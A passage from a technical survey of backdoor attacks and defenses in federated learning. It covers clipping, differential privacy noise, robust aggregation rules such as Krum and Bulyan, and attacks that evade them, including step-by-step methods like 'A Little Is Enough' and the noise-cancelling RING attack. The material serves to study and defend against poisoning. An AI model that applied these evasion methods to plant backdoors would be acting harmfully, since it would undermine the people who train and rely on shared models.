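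Clipping stops a single large injection, but the attacker can send another update in the next round. If every malicious update pushed in the same direction and honest training undid none of the change, seven rounds would move the model by 2.1 and complete the replacement. In practice, honest updates undo some of the change between attacks, so the backdoor grows only if they remove less than 0.3 per round. With 1,000 clients per round instead of ten, one clipped update moves the model by at most 0.003.

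Lowering the clipping bound weakens the attacker further but also slows learning. If honest updates have length 6 and the server clips them to 3, the model takes half as large a step. Clipping may shrink updates from clients with unusual data more than others, since those updates tend to be longer. Honest updates also shrink as the model converges, so a fixed bound slows learning most in the early rounds and lets an attacker's update be largest relative to honest ones near the end.

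Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this trade-off when they applied clipping and noise to their word-prediction task. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. With milder settings, the attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because the attack relied on long updates.

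### Clipping with weak noise

Sun and colleagues proposed having the server clip each update and then add Gaussian noise. They use far less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee would need, aiming to add just enough to disrupt the backdoor.

They tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person, and trained with 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model classify sevens written by 30 chosen people as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of those sevens, which earlier experiments had not allowed. One attacker took part in every round and used projected model replacement, with a scaling factor of about 30, to stay within the bound.

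With a bound of 3, the attack largely failed and the main task lost almost no accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so clipping rarely changed them, but the attacker had to find a working backdoor within 0.1 of the global model. A bound of 5 increased that distance to 0.17, which was enough for the attack to succeed. Adding weak noise at that bound reduced the backdoor's success without much effect on the main task.

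The paper is unclear about how much noise this took, because it gives 0.025 as the variance in one place and as the standard deviation in another. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about six times larger than if 0.025 is the standard deviation itself. The paper also gives no method for choosing the bound or the noise.

Sun and colleagues presented clipping as a defense against the attacks known in 2019 and expected that an attacker with many rounds might find better ones. In 2020, projected edge-case attacks got past both clipping and weak noise. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* describes another such attack, which targets text models and alters only the stored representations of a few rare words. When the bound was as tight and the noise as strong as possible without hurting clean performance, the backdoor was almost as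 strong at the end of training as it was without a defense. Doubling the noise noticeably harmed the main task, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 75%.

Clipping also requires the server to measure each update. It can't do this under secure aggregation, so clients would have to clip their own updates and prove they had done so.

### Whose data differential privacy protects, and who adds the noise

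Differential privacy (DP) puts a number on how much the training data may affect the result. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $A$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in A] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in A] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and more noise. Ignoring the small $\delta$, changing the dataset to its neighbour can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$, about 20 times when $\varepsilon = 3$, and almost 3,000 times when $\varepsilon = 8$. At the larger values, the formal guarantee is very weak, so any protection against backdoors must be shown in experiments.

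The differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Neighbouring datasets differ in one training example under record-level privacy, and in all of one client's data under client-level privacy. Client-level privacy fits the backdoor problem better because it limits the combined effect of everything a malicious client contributes. An attacker may have hundreds of poisoned examples, and record-level privacy limits the effect of only one.

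A separate choice is who adds the noise:

- The server can clip the updates, average them and add noise to the average. Clients must trust it to do so and to handle their individual updates properly.
- Each client can add noise before sending anything. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which clips the gradient of every training example and adds noise at each training step. This protects clients from a curious server, but a malicious client can skip the step.
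- Each client can add a small amount of noise and send its update through secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the noisy sum.

Google's mobile keyboard has used the first and third methods. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), its first production model with a formal privacy guarantee was a next-word predictor for Spanish, which dates from February 2022. The server added the noise. Google chose client-level privacy because one person contributes many examples. In June 2023 it launched a US English model that combined server noise with secure aggregation and noise from the devices. The purpose was privacy, and the paper reports no backdoor tests.

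### What full-strength noise does to a backdoor

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared record-level noise added by clients with client-level noise added by the server, and also tested clipping and weak noise. In the main digit experiment, 24 of 2,400 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, one of them malicious. The attacker turned a single corner pixel white and relabelled the image as zero.

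| Defense on EMNIST digits | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5, weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Record-level DP, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Record-level DP, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% |
| Client-level DP, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Client-level DP, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

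Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy defend better than clipping or weak noise, with a modest loss of accuracy, though their figures support a less favourable reading. The claim holds against clipping at a norm of 5, but clipping at 3 brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the best private model's and kept about 12 points more clean accuracy.

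Clean accuracy also fell on other tasks. For tweet sentiment, client-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 2.2$ cut the ASR from 95% to 15%, but clean accuracy fell from about 80% to 55%, barely better than guessing between two classes. On CIFAR-10, client-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 2.8$ cut the ASR from 90% to 8%, with clean accuracy at 78%, compared with 84% under attack without a defense. Word prediction lost only about three points of accuracy, but its three backdoors still succeeded 39–50% of the time.

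All these defenses weakened as the number of attackers grew. In a second digit experiment, all 100 clients took part in every round. With 50 attackers, clipping at 5 reduced the ASR from 98% to 47%. With 10 attackers, client-level privacy reduced the ASR from 67% to 20%, while clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

When honest clients added record-level noise but the attackers didn't, the backdoor became stronger than with no defense. Naseri and colleagues explain that privacy restricts the solutions honest clients can reach in local training, so a client that ignores the restriction can have a larger effect on the shared model. Relying on clients to add noise may therefore help the attacker.

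Full-strength noise helps keep training data private, which clipping barely does. In a test with four clients on CIFAR-100, a malicious client tried to tell whether a given image had been in the training data. It was right 75% of the time with no defense, 74% with clipping and 71% with weak noise. Record-level and client-level privacy reduced this to 55% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 68% and 69%. An operator that needs privacy also gets some backdoor resistance, but one that only wants to stop backdoors gains little for the accuracy it loses.

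### Why privacy noise weakens robust aggregation

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, showed that client-side noise for privacy conflicts with robust aggregation rules against malicious updates. Robust rules work because honest clients send similar updates, so malicious updates have to stay close to them or lose influence, but privacy noise makes the honest updates less similar.

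Their analysis covers clients that send one gradient per round. Let $G$ be an honest client's gradient, which varies with the examples it happens to draw, and let $\mathbb{E}[G]$ be the true gradient. The standard way to prove that a rule tolerates $f$ Byzantine clients out of $n$ is to show that

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G - \mathbb{E}[G] \rVert^2}}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[G] \rVert} \;\leq\; k(n, f)$$

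The left side compares the spread of honest gradients with the length of the true gradient. The limit $k(n, f)$ depends on the rule and shrinks as $f$ grows.

Now each honest client clips its gradients to length $G_{\max}$ and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. With batches of $b$ examples, the noise needs a standard deviation of

$$s = \frac{2\,G_{\max}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

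For a model with $d$ parameters, this adds $d s^2$ to the variance under the square root. The noise therefore has a typical length of $s\sqrt{d}$, while the true gradient can never be longer than $G_{\max}$. Larger models raise the ratio, and only larger batches or weaker privacy lower it.

For minimum-diameter averaging, a rule that averages the most tightly grouped $n - f$ gradients, the condition can hold only if

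$$\frac{f}{n} \;\leq\; \frac{C b}{8\sqrt{d} + C b}, \qquad C = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}$$

ResNet-50, an image network, has 25.6 million parameters. With batches of 50, $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the formula allows at most 0.03% Byzantine clients. Batches of 5,000 would raise the limit to only about 3%.

The condition is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, so a server that violates it loses the proof but may still have some protection. A small experiment by Guerraoui and colleagues suggests that there is also a practical loss. They trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients of which up to five were malicious. With batches of 50, training withstood either noise or attackers alone but suffered noticeably under both. It withstood the combination when the batch size was 500. The attackers were trying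 to disrupt training in general, so the experiment doesn't measure backdoors.

The argument applies to noise that clients add before aggregation. If the server applies the robust rule first and adds noise afterwards, the noise doesn't blur the updates that the rule compares.

### Hiding a backdoor behind privacy noise

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same conflict for backdoors in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. In their setup, clients add record-level noise with DP-SGD, and the server filters updates with one of six defenses. They first compared attackers who add the required noise with attackers who skip it.

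Without noise, malicious updates resemble each other more than honest ones do, and a filter can detect this similarity. Once every client adds noise, any two updates point in almost unrelated directions and lie far apart, so the filter removes honest and malicious updates almost indiscriminately. The noise also weakens the backdoor, so an attacker who adds it is well hidden but less effective.

The paper's new attack, RING, avoids this trade-off by coordinating the malicious clients. Each adds a random perturbation that looks like privacy noise, but the perturbations cancel when the server sums the updates, so their combined effect is almost that of an attack without noise. The idea comes from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces that look random individually.

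The table gives ASRs on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 5$, non-IID data and six malicious clients among the 30 in each round.

| Server's filter | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

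Only DeepSight and FLAME reliably caught the attackers who skipped the noise. Multi-Krum and FreqFed kept nearly all the malicious updates and fewer than half of the honest ones. Adding the required noise did not always weaken the attack much. At this privacy level, the compliant attack reached 97% without a filter, though it fell to 77% at the stricter $\varepsilon = 1$.

Across four image and text datasets and all six defenses, RING averaged an ASR of 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it. However, some of the attacked models were too inaccurate to be of much use. In supplementary CIFAR-10 tests without a filter, clean accuracy was about 26–36%, even with a weak privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 20$. The tweet classifier mostly scored 55–65% on a two-class task. The MNIST results are more informative because most of those models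 kept around 90% clean accuracy.

RING also needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. With exactly two, their perturbations are mirror images, and MESAS held the ASR on MNIST to 4%, but the ASR rose to 93% with four. When the server sampled clients at random and 5% of them were malicious, only about half of the rounds included at least two malicious clients, and the ASR on MNIST ranged from 21% to 72% across the defenses tested. When 20% of clients were malicious, it exceeded 97% in every setting. The attack is therefore a greater concern for a small consortium than for a large network of phones with few compromised devices.

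Since the attack hides in the noise, one response is to use less of it. At $\varepsilon = 10$, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed held RING to an ASR of 11–14% on MNIST, but the clients' data had weaker protection. Li and colleagues also examined several other countermeasures:

- **Dropping updates at random** should leave some perturbations without their counterparts. The ASR fell only slightly, and clean accuracy fell more.
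- **Setting a deadline** could exclude malicious clients, which need extra time to coordinate. In an illustrative calculation, a cutoff of about six seconds separated the two groups. It would work only if all clients had similar hardware and connections, and otherwise it would exclude honest clients with slow ones.
- **Reversing the filters** looks tempting where a defense mostly keeps malicious updates. But the pattern disappeared when the distribution of client data changed.
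- **Adding strong noise at the server** after aggregation prevents the malicious clients from cancelling all of it. On MNIST, this reduced the ASR from 99.9% to 42.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the level of random guessing.

In the last result, honest clients add noise to their updates and the server then adds more. If only the server adds noise, as in the early Gboard models, honest updates arrive without noise, so an attacker can't use RING to hide malicious updates by imitating it. But the clients then have to trust the server with their individual updates.

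## Aggregation rules that resist outliers

Norm clipping shortens a malicious update, but the server still averages it with the others. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits how much a minority of updates can change the result. Most of these rules come from research on training in data centres, where some machines may be Byzantine, meaning that a fault or an attack could make them send anything. The server can apply these rules without clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

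Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client. By the same algebra as in model replacement, a client that knows the other updates can choose its own so that the average, or any other sum with fixed non-zero weights, equals any vector it wants. Below, the server receives $n$ updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ in a round, $f$ of them from Byzantine clients, and the model has $d$ parameters.

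### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter $k$:

$$g_k = \mathrm{med}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \dots, \Delta_{n,k}\}$$

The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

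$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1 - 2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean gives the same protection if $\beta$, the fraction trimmed from each end, is at least the malicious share. The operator therefore has to estimate that share in advance, which the median doesn't require. A higher estimate is safer but discards more honest values.

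Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST digits, shuffled and divided evenly among 40 machines. Two machines trained on reversed labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. Under plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack was meant to damage the whole model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules stop backdoors.

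### Krum and Multi-Krum

The two rules above can produce an update that no client sent. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update and uses all of it:

1. For each update $\Delta_i$, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. Call this set $\mathcal{N}_i$.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours to get a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

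3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Counting only the nearest neighbours prevents a simple form of collusion. If the score included every distance, all but one of the malicious clients could send extreme updates that move the overall centre away from the honest group. The remaining malicious client could then send an update at that centre, and the rule would select it.

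The proof for Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it covers at most eight malicious clients out of 20. Computing all the scores takes on the order of $n^2(d + \log n)$ operations. With 20 hospitals, there are 190 pairs of updates to compare, but with 1,000 phones there are almost 500,000.

Krum also discards nearly all of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum keeps more of it by averaging $m$ selected updates. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a version in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats until it has $m$ updates. This multiplies the computation by $m$ and requires $2f + 2 < n - m$. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, but they left its proof as an open problem. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report the first proof that Multi-Krum is a robust rule. Their error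 bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better under realistic conditions.

### Geometric median and Bulyan

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) applies it to federated training under the name RFA:

$$g = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \lVert z - \Delta_i \rVert$$

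The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The ordinary average minimises squared distances, so distant updates influence it strongly. Minimising unsquared distances instead keeps an update's influence the same however far away it is, so malicious clients need at least half of the total weight to move the result arbitrarily far.

No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it with the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm. The algorithm starts with an estimate $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the updates, in which update $i$ has weight $\alpha_i / \max(\varepsilon, \lVert v - \Delta_i \rVert)$. Updates far from $v$ therefore count for less, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each iteration takes on the order of $nd$ operations. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) used three iterations.

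Rules that compare whole updates by distance are vulnerable in large models because small differences across many parameters add up to a large distance, as *Cronus* (2019) describes for Krum. If two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 1. An attacker can copy the honest average, change one parameter by 1, and be no farther from that average than the two honest updates are from each other. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that any rule that returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, fails a stricter definition of resilience that treats each parameter separately.

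Bulyan addresses this weakness by filtering twice. As *FedGraM* (2025) sets out the rule, the server first applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly until it has selected $\theta = n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $\theta - 2f$ values closest to it:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{\theta - 2f} \sum_{x \in M_k} x$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of values near the median. An extreme value in a single parameter may survive the first step but not the second. Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f + 3$, so it tolerates at most four malicious clients out of 20. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a version that keeps two fewer updates at each stage.

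### Reversing the step when clients disagree

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) proposes a rule designed specifically for backdoors. The robust learning rate (RLR) checks whether enough clients want to move a parameter in the same direction. If they don't, the server moves it the opposite way:

$$\eta_k = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{i,k})\right| \geq \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

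Suppose ten clients send updates and the threshold $\theta$ is 4. If eight increase a parameter and two decrease it, the signs add up to 6, which is above the threshold, so the server takes the normal step. If six increase it and four decrease it, the sum is 2, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the step. The idea is that a backdoor depends on parameters that only the malicious clients consistently push in one direction, so reversing those steps moves the model away from the backdoor.

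The threshold has to be greater than $f$. Otherwise, the malicious clients could decide the direction of the update to any parameter on which the honest clients are evenly split. It also can't exceed $n - 2f$, or the malicious clients could reverse a step on which all the honest clients agree. Both conditions can hold only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. Non-IID data make the choice harder because honest clients disagree more, so the server reverses useful steps more often.

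RLR changes only the learning rate, so the server can combine it with any aggregation rule. Because it uses only the signs of the updates, it doesn't limit a very large update that points in the same direction as the majority.

| Rule | Work for the server | Malicious clients tolerated | Maximum out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Sort $n$ values for each parameter | Fewer than $n/2$ | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | Sort $n$ values for each parameter | Up to $\beta n$, with $\beta < 1/2$ | 9 |
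| Krum | Compare all pairs of updates | $2f + 2 < n$ | 8 |
| Multi-Krum, repeated $m$ times | $m$ runs of Krum | $2f + 2 < n - m$ | 6 for $m = 5$ |
| Geometric median | A few weighted averages | Fewer than $n/2$ | 9 |
| Bulyan with Krum | $n - 2f$ runs of Krum, then a median for each parameter | $n \geq 4f + 3$ | 4 |
| RLR | Add up $n$ signs for each parameter | Fewer than $n/3$ | 6 |

These limits apply to each round separately, so the malicious share of the clients randomly sampled for a round can exceed the limit even when the share among all clients is well below it.

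### An example with five updates

Suppose the model has one parameter and four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075. A fifth, malicious client sends 5.0. The plain average rises to 1.86. The median is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 5.0 and averages the other three values to get 1.13.

For Krum, $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 has neighbours 0.9 and 1.1 and a score of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The scores for 0.9 and 1.1 are both 0.05, the score for 1.3 is 0.13, and the score for 5.0 is 28.9. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

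Now the attacker sends 1.25 instead, a value between two honest ones.

| Rule | Malicious value 5.0 | Malicious value 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.86 | 1.11 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the three lowest Krum scores | 1.00 | 1.12 |

None of the rules identifies 1.25 as an outlier. The trimmed mean now includes it and is slightly farther from the honest average than the plain average is. The one-pass version of Multi-Krum in the last row excluded 5.0, but it selects 1.25 because that update now has the second-lowest score. Krum still selects 1.0, although 1.25 comes close with a score of 0.025.

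The geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median, so it gives 1.1 in both cases. RLR takes the normal step because all five values are positive, so if it were combined with plain averaging, the 5.0 would still count in the average. Bulyan can't run because it needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker.

A shift of a few hundredths looks harmless, but the attacker can make one in every parameter and in every round.

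### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule Byzantine-resilient if its output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, and if its random variation stays within limits set by that of the honest gradients. They assume that honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution. Under further conditions on the loss and the learning rate, they show that training with Krum reaches a region where the true gradient $\nabla Q$ is small:

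$$\lVert \nabla Q \rVert \leq \eta(n, f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

In this bound, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical length of the random error in one honest gradient. The factor $\eta(n, f)$ is a property of Krum, not a learning rate, and is about 9.5 when four of 20 clients are malicious and about 28 when eight are. Inside that region, the malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice.

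Yin and colleagues instead measured how far the trained model ends up from the best possible one. If each client holds $q$ examples from the same distribution, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt{q}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the malicious clients, and the second is ordinary sampling error. With 100 clients, the two terms are equal when ten clients are malicious. For strongly convex losses, which have a single well-defined minimum, the trimmed mean matches this limit up to constant and logarithmic factors. The median has an additional error of order $1/q$, which matters when clients have few examples.

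The formula leaves out the number of parameters, which is a serious omission for neural networks. The theorems for the median require

$$\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{dL}{n - f}} + \frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt{q}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor and $S$ bounds the skewness of the gradients. If $L$ is at least 1, a model with a million parameters would need more than four million clients per round to satisfy the condition. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends both rules mainly for models with few parameters.

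Even when the conditions hold, these theorems don't rule out a backdoor. They concern the loss on ordinary data, where triggered inputs rarely or never appear. A neural network has many parameter settings with low loss on ordinary data, and some of them contain the backdoor. Training can therefore converge as the theorems guarantee and still produce a backdoored model.

### Why non-IID data make some error unavoidable

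The proofs above assume that honest clients have similar data. When they don't, a server can't always tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one. Suppose ten clients send updates for one parameter, two of them sending 1 and eight sending 0. There are two possible explanations:

- The two clients that sent 1 are malicious, so the honest average is 0.
- The two clients that sent 1 are honest and have unusual data, while two of the other eight are malicious. The honest average is then 2/8, or 0.25.

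The server sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so any output it chooses is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. If $G^2$ is the variance among the honest updates, the same argument gives a squared error of at least

$$\frac{f}{4(n - 2f)}\,G^2$$

Collecting more examples per client reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't help here because the clients' data really do differ.

Robust rules can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. Suppose all ten clients are honest, and the three that hold images of a rare class send 1 while the other seven send 0. The average is 0.3, but the median is 0 and Krum picks one of the zeros, so with either rule the model may never learn the rare class.

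Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the updates more alike before the server applies the robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, and applies the rule to the group averages. With pairs, the ten updates above become five averages. The median of these is 0.5 if the three 1s land in different pairs, which happens two times out of three, and 0 otherwise. Because the server reshuffles every round, the step averages about 0.33 over many rounds, close to the true mean of 0.3.

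Larger groups reduce the differences further, but each malicious update can corrupt the average of its whole group. If two of 20 clients are malicious, groups of two leave up to two bad averages out of ten, and groups of four leave up to two out of five. Groups of five could leave two out of four, so the bad averages would no longer be a minority.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the same example, with $f = 2$, each 0 becomes the average of seven zeros and a one, or 0.125. Each 1 becomes the average of three ones and five zeros, or 0.375. The median rises from 0 to 0.125, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 0.25. Finding the neighbours requires comparing all pairs of updates, as in Krum.

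Both methods reduce the harm to clients with unusual data and make it harder for an attacker to hide among very different updates. But neither removes a malicious update that lies well inside the honest range. In the earlier example with 1.25, all five mixed updates would include the malicious value.

### Hiding inside the honest variance

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this kind of small shift into an attack on trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. They tested it on machines with IID data, a setting that should favour the defenses. The attacker proceeds as follows:

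1. It trains honestly on the machines it controls and uses the results to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every parameter $j$. It doesn't need to see any honest update.
2. It calculates how many standard deviations $z$ it can move a parameter while some honest values are probably still more extreme.
3. It trains a backdoored model with a penalty for moving outside this range, then forces every parameter back into $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$.
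4. All the malicious machines send the same result.

Suppose 24 of 50 machines are malicious. The attacker needs two honest machines to join them in a majority of 26. It therefore looks for the value that 4% of a normal distribution exceeds, which is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If all the malicious machines send that value, it probably becomes the median.

Krum is vulnerable because honest updates are far from the average in a large model. If the parameters vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. A malicious update that is $0.2\sigma$ from the mean in every parameter has a squared distance of only $1.04d\sigma^2$ to an honest one, so it looks more typical than the honest updates do.

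The backdoor experiments used 51 machines, 12 of them malicious, and a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations. The trigger was a bright 5×5 square in the corner of the image. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
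| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The plain average resisted the attack because 39 honest machines diluted a very small shift. On MNIST, the attack success rate (ASR) was 36.9% under averaging and at least 99.9% under each robust rule, with accuracy falling by less than one point. Averaging is still unsafe, because its ASR on MNIST reached 100% when the attacker allowed shifts of one standard deviation and gave the backdoor more weight in training.

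An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop of four to eight points on CIFAR-10, but Baruch and colleagues argue that an operator training a model on a new task would have no baseline for comparison. The CIFAR-10 network was weak by the standards of the time, which may have made the attack easier.

Bulyan's extra filtering didn't help, partly because its first step makes the malicious group relatively larger. With 51 machines and $f = 12$, it keeps 27 updates, which may include all 12 malicious ones. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about attacks on overall accuracy. It found that Bulyan did worse against *A Little Is Enough* than either trimmed mean or Multi-Krum alone, and it attributes this to the first step discarding honest clients. But Bulyan avoided complete failure against attacks that fully evade one of its two parts.

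### An attacker who sees every honest update

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses against a much better-informed attacker, one that knows the aggregation rule, the rule's settings and all the honest updates in every round before it sends its own updates. Few real attackers could learn this much, but a defense that withstands this attacker should also withstand a weaker one.

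The attack depends on the rule. Against norm bounding, which is another name for norm clipping, the attacker scales its update to exactly the permitted length. Against Krum, it moves its update from the backdoored model towards the honest average:

$$\Delta' = a\,\Delta_{\text{mal}} + (1 - a)\,\Delta_{\text{honest}}$$

It simulates Krum to test different values of $a$, narrowing the range up to ten times, and submits the most malicious version that Krum still selects.

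With 20 clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one malicious client achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% under norm bounding and 97% under Krum. Median-of-means, which resembles bucketing because it takes the median of group averages, withstood one malicious client but failed against two, with an ASR of almost 100%.

Fenaux and colleagues say that one malicious client defeats norm bounding at any threshold that still lets the model learn. But their table reports only one result for norm bounding, which is thin evidence for a claim about every such threshold. The claim also doesn't match the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which tight clipping largely stopped a single attacker with almost no loss of accuracy. The two studies used different models, data and attacks, so the claim may not hold beyond the setting Fenaux and colleagues tested.

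One proposed defense is based on the distance between malicious and honest updates. Robust rules and filters work best when this distance is large, while fine-tuning the aggregated model on clean data works best when it is small, because the backdoor is then only weakly embedded. Either defense alone leaves a range of distances at which an attack succeeds. Combining them might eliminate that range, if every backdoor that gets past the rules and filters is weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

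The fine-tuning step uses a learning rate that rises and falls on a schedule. Fenaux and colleagues also had to clip the gradients, because the high rates often destroyed the model otherwise. They combined fine-tuning with several existing defenses, including FLAME and Multi-Metrics, which filter out unusual updates. They counted a defense as broken if the attack success rate exceeded 50%.

| First defense | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Malicious clients needed with fine-tuning | ASR with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
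|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |

The last three rows give the ASR with eight malicious clients, the most that Fenaux and colleagues tried. The ASR for these three combinations also stayed below 50% on MNIST and on a non-IID split of CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The researchers describe the combinations as undefeated.

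That description depends heavily on the 50% cutoff. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, more than a third of triggered images still produced the attacker's label, which would be a serious failure in most applications. Clean accuracy was also 5 to 10 points below the 85% the undefended model reached with eight malicious clients.

The server needs clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. In the main experiments, it had 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, slightly fewer than the average client held. A hospital consortium might collect such a set, but a keyboard app provider that promises never to see users' messages would find it harder.

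The attacker was also less adaptive towards the combined defense than the paper's description suggests. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks designed for the first defense and argued that an attack optimal against that defense must also be optimal against the combination. This holds only if the distance from honest updates determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. However, two backdoors at the same distance can differ in durability, as Neurotoxin and Chameleon showed for later honest training. An attacker could therefore keep the distance that Krum accepts and train the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, but the experiments don't include such an attack.

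## Detecting malicious updates by clustering and anomaly scores

Anomaly detectors try to identify the clients that sent malicious updates, whereas most robust aggregation rules only limit the effect of those updates. The server measures and compares the clients' updates, drops those that look abnormal, and averages the rest. When this works, the remaining honest updates count in full and the operator learns which clients to ban. As with robust aggregation, the main difficulty is honest clients with unusual data.

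### What an update can reveal

A malicious client trains on an extra task that honest clients don't have, and each detector relies on a trace that this task might leave in the update. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine detectors and the measurements they use. The table lists the main measurements and shows why each can mislead.

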